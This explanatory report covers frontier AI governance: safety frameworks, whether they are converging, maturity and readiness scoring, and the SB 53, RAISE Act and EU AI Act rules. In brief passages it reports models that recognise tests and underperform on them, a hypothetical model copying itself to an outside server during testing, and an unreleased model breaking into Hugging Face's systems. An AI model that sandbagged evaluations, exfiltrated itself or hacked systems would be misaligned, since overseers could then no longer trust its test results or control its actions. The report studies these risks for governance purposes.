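# Frontier AI governance and transformative AI: whether practices are converging and whether maturity models can measure readiness

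## What convergence, maturity and transformative AI mean

Frontier AI governance covers the company policies, laws, standards and institutions that deal with risks from the most capable AI systems. Developers in the United States and China build most of these systems, and people almost everywhere use them. *Frontier AI Governance*, a short account from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, gives the usual reason for treating the governance of these systems as a separate field: their capabilities are often unprecedented, which makes their risks hard to assess. This gives developers a strong reason to assess risks rigorously and governments a strong reason to want to see what developers are doing.

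Since 2023, companies and governments have adopted similar practices, including publishing safety policies, testing models for dangerous abilities, reporting incidents and bringing in outside reviewers. Some observers take this as a sign that practice is converging, and several groups have begun to score the "maturity" or "readiness" of companies and countries. People use these terms loosely. "Convergence" can mean that two governments use the same phrase, or that they would punish the same omission. Readers can also easily mistake a high maturity or readiness score for evidence that a system is safe.

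### General-purpose AI, frontier AI and safety frameworks

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Chess engines and programs that only read X-rays fall outside this definition. A model is the trained program itself. A system combines a model with other parts, such as a chat interface. An agent is a system that can use tools and carry out complex tasks with little or no human oversight.

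*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) explains that generality concerns the range of tasks a model can do, while frontier status concerns how well it does them compared with its contemporaries. An old or small chatbot can therefore be general-purpose without being near the frontier.

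Lawmakers want a firmer line than "particularly capable", and some have set thresholds for the computing used in training. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on transparency for frontier developers, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes "systemic risk" above a tenth of that, 10²⁵. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the World Internet Conference, reject fixed thresholds and define frontier AI by capability alone. Their definition includes models at the frontier of a specialised domain, so it could cover an advanced biology model that the definition used by Bengio and colleagues would exclude. A compute threshold is easier to check than a capability definition, but it becomes outdated as developers need less computing to reach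 the same capability. A capability definition adapts to such advances, but it works only if someone can measure the capability.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with one. METR calls these documents "frontier safety policies", and an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists "Frontier AI Frameworks" and "Safety and Security Frameworks" as alternatives.

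Most of these documents rely on if-then commitments. The developer promises to strengthen safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a capability threshold, meaning a stated level of dangerous ability. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that crosses it needs better protection against theft and tighter controls on use. The developer writes the threshold and usually also judges whether a model has reached it.

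### Transformative AI

The standard definition of transformative AI comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. The term means AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on the technology's effect on society, not on how the system works or how closely it resembles a human mind.

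Karnofsky, who put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10 percent or more, saw that this left a great deal to judgement and added a more detailed version. An AI system meets it by fitting any one of three descriptions:

- It could perform all the necessary functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people come to see as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people.
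- It is surveillance technology, an autonomous weapon or some other AI-centred technology advanced enough to be the main driver of the transition itself.

Karnofsky meant the longer definition to help a person judge at a given moment whether transformative AI had arrived. Only the jobs test really allows that. The other two depend on what mainly drove a historic transition, which historians can settle only afterwards. A regulator who wanted duties to begin when AI becomes transformative would have to tie them to something that can be measured earlier, such as particular abilities.

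Readers often underestimate the scale of change that "transformative AI" implies. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. Muehlhauser notes that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" typically refers to something far smaller.

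"Transformative" also has a weaker sense. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) start from practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try. They grade such change by how broad and how extreme it is. "Narrowly transformative" AI would permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Only "radically transformative" AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution, the level Karnofsky simply calls transformative. They leave open whether the lower levels would come first. If not, governments could face the largest changes without smaller ones as a warning.

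Artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence are defined by ability. Bengio and colleagues define AGI as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Karnofsky expects that either would probably be transformative, but AI could be transformative without being either. AI that sped up a few crucial sciences could remake the economy while remaining poor at much that people do easily. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford University, also distinguishes the size of a change from the versatility of a machine. It adds the condition that the transition would take much less time than the earlier revolutions did, which Karnofsky's wording does not include.

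### Four senses of convergence

The EU, the United States and China all write about AI safety, risk and accountability, but they may not mean the same things by those words. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) mapped which terms occur close together in official texts from 2023 to 2025, using a fifteen-word window and a measure that discounts common words. The term most strongly tied to "safety" was "health" in the EU texts and "robustness" in the American texts, while in the Chinese texts the term most strongly tied to *anquan* was "stability". Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same word. Part of the contrast may come from translation, since *anquan* means both safety and security, and word patterns in policy texts don't show what officials enforce. The finding is still a good reason to treat a shared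 vocabulary as weak evidence of shared rules.

Regimes can also converge in form by using the same governance instruments, such as safety frameworks, capability thresholds, evaluations and incident reports, even if the legal status of those instruments differs. They converge in force when they also place comparable enforceable duties on the same kinds of actor. Schwab and colleagues studied middle powers, which host no frontier developer but have influence as markets or rule-makers, and found that they "converge on form, but diverge on force".

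For incident reporting, Schwab and colleagues divide an enforceable duty into four elements: an addressee who receives the report, a trigger, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. They argue that if any of these is missing, nobody can enforce the duty in practice. Checking for the four elements is a quick way to find empty duties, but the test is somewhat strict. A law that demands a report "without undue delay" sets no fixed deadline, yet a court could well find six months too long.

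The last sense is convergence in conduct, where companies under different regimes do the same things. It is the hardest to establish because most of what happens inside a company is private, while laws and guidance are public.

Suppose that two invented countries, Arvia and Belland, both announce that they require frontier developers to report serious incidents.

| | Arvia | Belland |
|---|---|---|
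| Legal form | Act of parliament | Ministry guideline |
| Duty | Report serious incidents | Have a procedure for reporting serious incidents |
| Addressee | National AI regulator | None named |
| Trigger | Death, serious injury or failure of critical infrastructure | "Serious incident", undefined |
| Period | 72 hours | "Promptly" |
| Consequence | Fine | None |

One developer sells the same model in both countries. A water company in each country uses an agent built on that model to run its pumps, and in the same week both agents make the same error and cut off a city's water for a day. In Arvia, the developer notifies the regulator on the second day, and the regulator warns every other water company. In Belland, the developer's lawyers read the guideline, confirm that a reporting procedure is on file, and write up the event for internal use, so the other water companies there hear nothing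 and leave their agents running.

An official comparing the two countries by heading would tick "incident reporting" for both. The countries use the same vocabulary and the same kind of instrument, but they impose different duties, and the developer acted differently in each.

Belland is realistic. Schwab and colleagues found that the United Kingdom's single operative provision on serious incident reporting calls on firms to have reporting procedures, but not to report anything. Non-binding guidance can also carry more force than its legal status suggests. Japan has no binding law among the instruments they mapped, yet a Japanese interviewee told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey" because of pressure from government purchasing. That is one person's account, though they describe something similar in the United Arab Emirates, where a bank that ignores the central bank's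 formally non-binding guidance risks its licence. Belland might therefore receive prompt reports without any enforceable duty if its companies treated guidance this way, and Arvia might receive few despite its duty if its regulator had no staff to investigate.

### Maturity, readiness and safety

A maturity model is an ordered scale that rates how developed and dependable an organisation's processes are. Software engineering made the format popular. On a typical scale, staff at the lowest level improvise, while those at the highest follow a documented process, measure how well it works and correct it. A high rating is a reason to expect the organisation to carry out the process properly next time.

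Readiness means being prepared for something in particular. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh define governance readiness as the degree to which a country is prepared to address frontier AI risks, and they judge it by publicly verifiable arrangements in areas such as law, institutions, evaluation and incident reporting. A country may have a response centre and a reporting line for AI-assisted cyberattacks but no plan for a model that its developer can no longer control. The phrase "ready for transformative AI" leaves unclear which danger a country is prepared for, because the definition of transformative AI specifies only the size of the change. Mass unemployment and pervasive state surveillance could each follow from AI that fits one of Karnofsky's descriptions, and a government would prepare for them through different laws and ministries.

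Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. They define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity.

A developer can score well on maturity and still run a high risk. It might test every model for help with biological weapons, use the same trained staff each time, keep full records and pay an outside auditor to check them. But if a model can tell the test from real use and performs worse in the test, the developer will consistently record reassuring results for a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often than before. A start-up with no written procedures may pose very little risk because its model can do very little. An assessor who wants to infer safety from a maturity score needs separate evidence that following the process reduces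 harm.

### Convergence on a weak practice

If regimes converge, a developer can prepare one set of tests for several markets, regulators can compare the results, and a company gains less by moving to a lenient country. These benefits depend on the quality of the shared practice. Bengio and colleagues judge the effectiveness of safety frameworks to be uncertain, because standardised external audits do not exist and the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation or nuclear power. They also warn that policymakers who act too early can entrench interventions that do not work. While that uncertainty lasts, variety has some value, because regulators who use different tests may catch problems that a single shared test would miss.

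Suppose Belland drops its guideline and copies Arvia's act word for word, and every developer obeys it. The two countries now agree in vocabulary, instruments, duties and conduct. During a test, a model copies itself to an outside server, and staff delete the copy before it does any damage. Because nobody has died and no infrastructure has failed, the developer owes neither country a report. None of the real jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped had a duty to report near misses either. Each further country that adopts Arvia's text will also lack this duty, leaving one fewer place where a regulator might have learned of the escape.

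## What company safety frameworks share and where they differ

### How a framework works

To write a safety framework, a developer starts with a threat model, a plausible path from an AI model's abilities to catastrophic harm. In the policies METR compared in December 2025, the most common threat models are help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and automated AI research, which could speed up progress in every other dangerous ability. The developer then sets a capability threshold, which describes what an AI model would have to be able to do to make that path possible.

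OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds in each. A model reaches "High" if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and "Critical" if it would create a new kind of danger. In biology, a High model gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. A Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole laboratory process itself when connected to the right equipment.

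Testers then check what the model can do. They may set it expert questions, study how much it helps novices, or ask it to automate part of the work. Poor testing can make a dangerous model look harmless, so many developers promise "full capability elicitation", meaning tests that draw out everything the model can do. Such tests are easy to get wrong. Anthropic (2026) admits in its running log of policy changes that some of its early tests lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. Even good tests can be inconclusive. In February 2026 the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like.

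Some safeguards triggered by a threshold protect the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without restrictions. Others limit what users can do, for example with filters that block dangerous requests. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, argue that a developer should pair each threshold with a measurable standard for the safeguards. They say the developer should also explain why meeting that standard keeps the remaining risk within its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether the safeguards are sufficient.

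The last step is deciding whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make that decision and then inform the board. OpenAI promises not to release a model rated High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to have safeguards in place for a model rated Critical even during development.

OpenAI went through these steps with its model Astra in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, and further tests confirmed that it was. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the model can break into many well-defended systems through previously unknown weaknesses, given suitable tools and access, without a human directing the individual steps. OpenAI had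 meanwhile paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It did so partly because another unreleased OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the episode is weak evidence of what a threshold achieves by itself.

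### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed by August 2024, when METR first compared such policies. Frameworks spread more widely because of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks, and four more signed later. By March 2025, METR could compare twelve policies, adding those of Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

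Adoption then stalled, and METR's December edition covers the same twelve companies. The other eight of the twenty signatories had not produced a comparable document. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six that had still published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices.

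Three of those eight, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, are Chinese. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed the AI Safety Commitments of China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, set up safety teams and be open about what their models can and cannot do. The commitments do not require companies to publish their own thresholds.

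The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a closer Chinese counterpart to the Western frameworks. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, first published it in 2025 and released a second edition in July 2026. Its "red lines" mark risks that a developer should never accept, and its "yellow lines" give early warning that a model is approaching one. The framework is a template for developers, so a Chinese company takes on duties under it only by adopting it. It is similar in form to Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, but a shared template is weaker evidence of convergence than a policy in which a company names its own thresholds and says what it will do on reaching them.

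### What the twelve policies have in common

METR checked the twelve policies for the same nine elements in both 2025 editions and counted how many policies contained each.

| Element | March 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 11 | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 8 | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 7 | 8 |
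| Full capability elicitation | 7 | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | 9 |
| Accountability | 10 | 12 |
| Plans to update the policy | 12 | 12 |

Four counts rose and none fell. All the increases came from Cohere, Nvidia and xAI, which were catching up, at least in their written frameworks, by adding elements that most of the other companies already had.

The UK government's AI Security Institute arrived at much the same outline. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, sorts the practices into three areas: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance. Some of this agreement is to be expected, since both organisations drew on the companies' own policies and on the same small circle of experts and officials.

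METR counts a weak version of an element the same as a strong one. "Accountability", for example, requires only an intention to set up internal and external oversight. The content under each heading also varies widely. G42, a company in Abu Dhabi, watches for models that could help with biological threats and cyberattacks. Cohere, which sells to businesses, concentrates on malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. Meta defines its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the same ability could count for less once rival products offer it.

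A more worrying gap is that two of the nine policies with thresholds, Magic's and xAI's, don't promise full elicitation, while the other seven do. METR notes that both companies also rely unusually heavily on benchmark scores. A numerical limit offers little protection if the developer hasn't committed to getting the model's best performance on the benchmark, even though it looks stricter than a verbal limit.

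Stelling and colleagues checked the same twelve companies' frameworks for practices used in older high-risk industries and found several missing from almost all of them. Most companies had no process for discovering kinds of danger they had not already listed. For the risk of losing control of a model, they tended to describe research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use. Many also avoided firm commitments on the most important decisions, saying for example that they "may consider" pausing development. Two policies can therefore both include a condition for halting development even though only one requires the company to halt.

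### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared

The frameworks of the three companies that published first have since diverged. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. OpenAI was still applying its 2025 framework's thresholds to Astra in September 2026, although it had announced a rewrite in August. The entries for Google DeepMind describe version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as METR recorded it in December 2025.

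| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
| Triggers | Four thresholds | High and Critical in each area | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
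| Security | Keeps or improves current protections; recommends more for the whole industry | Appropriate controls during development from High upwards | Commitment to protect model weights |
| Halting | Promises delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | No deployment at High, and safeguards during development at Critical | Conditions for halting both deployment and development |
| Outside review | Compulsory in some cases; yearly check on procedure | Stated intention | Stated intention |

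A company's choice of risk categories can determine whether its framework requires safeguards. Astra's hacking ability triggered OpenAI's highest threshold but would cross none of Anthropic's four, because none of them concerns cyberattacks. Anthropic deals with other misuse through its usage policy and may well add safeguards there, but its framework would not require them. The companies also differ on manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own between METR's two editions that year.

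Even when frameworks cover the same risk, they measure it against different baselines. For biological weapons, OpenAI compares a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021, while Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Anthropic has a separate threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, which a model reaches if a well-funded team could use it instead of recruiting one of the few hundred or so leading specialists. That comparison allows the team to use the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents a developer from excusing a dangerous model on the grounds that it adds little to other recent models.

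The hardest threshold to define has been automated AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further. Doubled speed means two years of progress in one. If a normal year triples both computing power and algorithmic efficiency, effective scale grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9, so a year at double speed would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

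In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold is crossed only if overall progress speeds up. It would not be crossed if AI tools did much of the work but only made up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and steady progress gives little reason to expect that. However, a laboratory could come to depend heavily on AI to do its research without ever crossing the threshold.

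Anthropic uses this definition to decide when outside review is compulsory. The company must bring in an external reviewer if a risk report covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would consider important. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete text and may publish their disagreements. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review at any time. Anthropic is working towards external review of all other reports.

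Anthropic separates its own security commitments from its recommendations for the industry. It promises to maintain its "ASL-3" protections, which since May 2025 have not been required to withstand sophisticated insiders. For models past the research threshold, it recommends roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, which is strong enough to resist very capable attackers. Anthropic promises ambitious security research towards that level but does not promise to reach it.

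Anthropic and OpenAI now handle legal requirements in documents separate from their safety frameworks. OpenAI (2026), for example, published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

### Revisions that strengthened or loosened the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. Anthropic keeps such a log, which shows that it has both strengthened and weakened its commitments.

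In October 2024 the company added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI research. In the same revision it doubled the longest interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after missing the old deadline by three days. It said the shorter interval had led staff to put frequent tests ahead of better ones. It also changed how it treats a model's ability to survive and replicate without human help, which had been a threshold that triggered stronger safeguards and became a "checkpoint" that triggers more testing. In March 2025 it added a threshold for AI that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.

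Most of these changes have a plausible technical reason. Several also made the policy easier to comply with, and the company that made the changes was bound by the policy.

OpenAI made its main revision in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes it as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for safeguards. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing because the first version had defined Critical persuasion as the power to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. A model with that power would seem to be a severe danger. OpenAI would have had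 a stronger case arguing that such a model was unlikely.

The revision also changed the rule for release. OpenAI could previously deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or below, whereas the new rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early review, welcomed the clearer structure and the new attention to misaligned models inside the company. It objected that OpenAI generally did not specify how much assurance safeguards must provide, and that the document was therefore not much of a commitment.

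Anthropic made the largest change in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped the unconditional promise not to proceed without adequate safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before 3.0, still describes a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures that keep risks acceptable.

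In exchange, Anthropic mostly added disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. Each report must explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, bases its case about misaligned models on eight numbered claims, one of which is that harm from hidden, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Outsiders can examine and dispute such an argument much more easily than a bare statement that a model is safe.

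Anthropic also sets public safety goals and grades its own progress. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met one goal, building an automated system to find ways around its weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic can change these goals, and missing one does not oblige it to stop anything.

METR found that nine companies had thresholds. For five of them (Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon), METR's March and December 2025 editions quote the same general passage on thresholds and list the same threats. The documents do not support some press coverage that describes a more general retreat. A caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* says that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds "only to move the goalposts as competitive pressures mounted". The figure of nine probably comes from METR's count.

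That leaves four companies whose entries changed during 2025. xAI replaced a draft with a final version, and Google DeepMind widened its list of risks. Anthropic and OpenAI loosened some terms, and Anthropic gives competition as a reason for its 2026 rewrite. The claim is therefore partly fair for those two companies. Applying it to all nine would require evidence that the others made later or less visible changes.

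### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic cites a collective action problem as its reason for giving up its unconditional promise. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The company says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

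In its policy, Anthropic now promises to delay a model in two situations, both limited to models past the automated research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

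If Anthropic is instead level with a careless rival, neither promise applies, although this is when a pause would hurt the company most and perhaps benefit everyone else most. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even then, and it remains free to do so. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reports critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new policy abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Calvin is right about the text of the policy, but it is unclear whether Anthropic would have kept the old promise in a real race. If not, that promise was worth less than it appeared.

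The Decoder reported that OpenAI has a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not increase. The condition is meant to keep safeguards from weakening, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively. If one company relaxes its safeguards because a rival has none, a third can cite both to justify doing the same. Each step may add little risk to what already exists, but the total keeps growing.

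Imitation can also raise companies' standards, an effect that Anthropic's chief executive calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, but the mechanism is believable for practices that are visible and fairly cheap. Under Anthropic's policy, if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, though it will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

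Between 2023 and 2026, more companies published frameworks, named the threats they cover and described their oversight. On the more demanding commitment to stop when safeguards fall short, METR's count rose slightly during 2025, but then Anthropic, which had pioneered the commitment, made it conditional. Anthropic has since done more than its framework requires at least once. In November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. It took both steps voluntarily and could reverse them at will.

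Both companies now want outside parties to set minimum safety standards. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that the two companies' frameworks may need to become widely mandated standards.

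President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord is the closest thing so far to a common minimum standard. The signatories promise to monitor their models, have an internal team check whether the monitoring works, use an independent external auditor or evaluator, and report the findings to a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it establishes no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could each pass an outside audit after very different tests.

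## How laws in Europe, American states and China turn practice into duties

Without legislation, a company does not break the law merely by departing from its own safety framework. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to write a framework and follow it. The European Union instead places duties directly on developers and accepts a good framework as part of the evidence that they have met them. China began with rules about what AI services may show the public.

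### The American route: follow what you wrote

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires each large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. The words "comply with" turn a company policy into a legal duty. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

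SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights and the risks of models it uses internally. The company decides what to put under each heading. The law does not set a capability threshold, prescribe a safeguard or specify when a developer must stop.

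The strength of the duty therefore depends on how the company worded its own framework. Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model past a certain threshold until outside experts have tested its safeguards, while another writes that it "may consider" a delay. If both release such a model without that testing, the Attorney General has a case against the first and probably none against the second. Even the first case might be difficult because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A cautious company lawyer therefore has a reason to prefer the softer wording, which is the opposite of what the legislature wanted.

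SB 53 has some checks on developers weakening their frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, although statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Employees who work on the most serious risks can take their concerns to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. These provisions make such changes easier to see, but a developer can still weaken its framework and then comply with the weaker version.

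California's governor presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed it closely when it rewrote its RAISE Act through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The amendment's legislative findings open with California's first sentence, changing only the name of the state. Illinois came third with SB 315, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three laws use the same core template.

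California and New York require frameworks to cover the same ten subjects, but the wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, whereas New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* calls these duties identical, but a New York official could use the state's wording to reject a vague framework that California would have to accept. New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to make further rules, so the state could tighten its requirements without new legislation.

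New York lowered the penalties in its RAISE Act when it brought the law closer to California's. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original act allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final version allows up to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept its deadline for reporting incidents, which is much shorter than California's.

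### The European route: meet the duty, and show how

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Even providers that have never written a safety framework must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* notes.

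The Act says little about how to do any of this. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted, provides the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses to sign must still meet its duties under the Act. Under the text of Article 55 reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard. The Code states, however, that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

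A signatory must adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. The framework sets out tiers of risk, explains which risks the company will accept, describes the safeguards needed at each tier and estimates when a model will exceed the highest tier the company has reached so far. Before putting a model on the market, the signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

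At least once a year, signatories must also assess whether their frameworks are still adequate and whether they have followed them, recording any departures and the reasons for them. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy of each framework within five business days of its approval. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

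The company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, as it does in California, but it must justify that decision to a regulator that can judge its reasons against the duty to mitigate systemic risk. The developer that wrote "may consider" would face little risk of action by California's Attorney General, but the AI Office could ask why that was an adequate way to control the risk.

The American laws require more public disclosure than the EU Code. All three states require large developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security. Signatories to the EU Code need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The European public may therefore know less about a model than the American public, while European regulators may know more about it than American regulators do.

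### The four sets of rules compared

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; no revenue test | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall only on those with yearly revenue above $500 million | As in California | As in California |
| What they publish | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk | Framework, and a transparency report with each new model | As in California | As in California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
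| Incident deadlines | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm (Code) | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | As in New York |
| Outside audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions (Code); no yearly compliance audit | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance |
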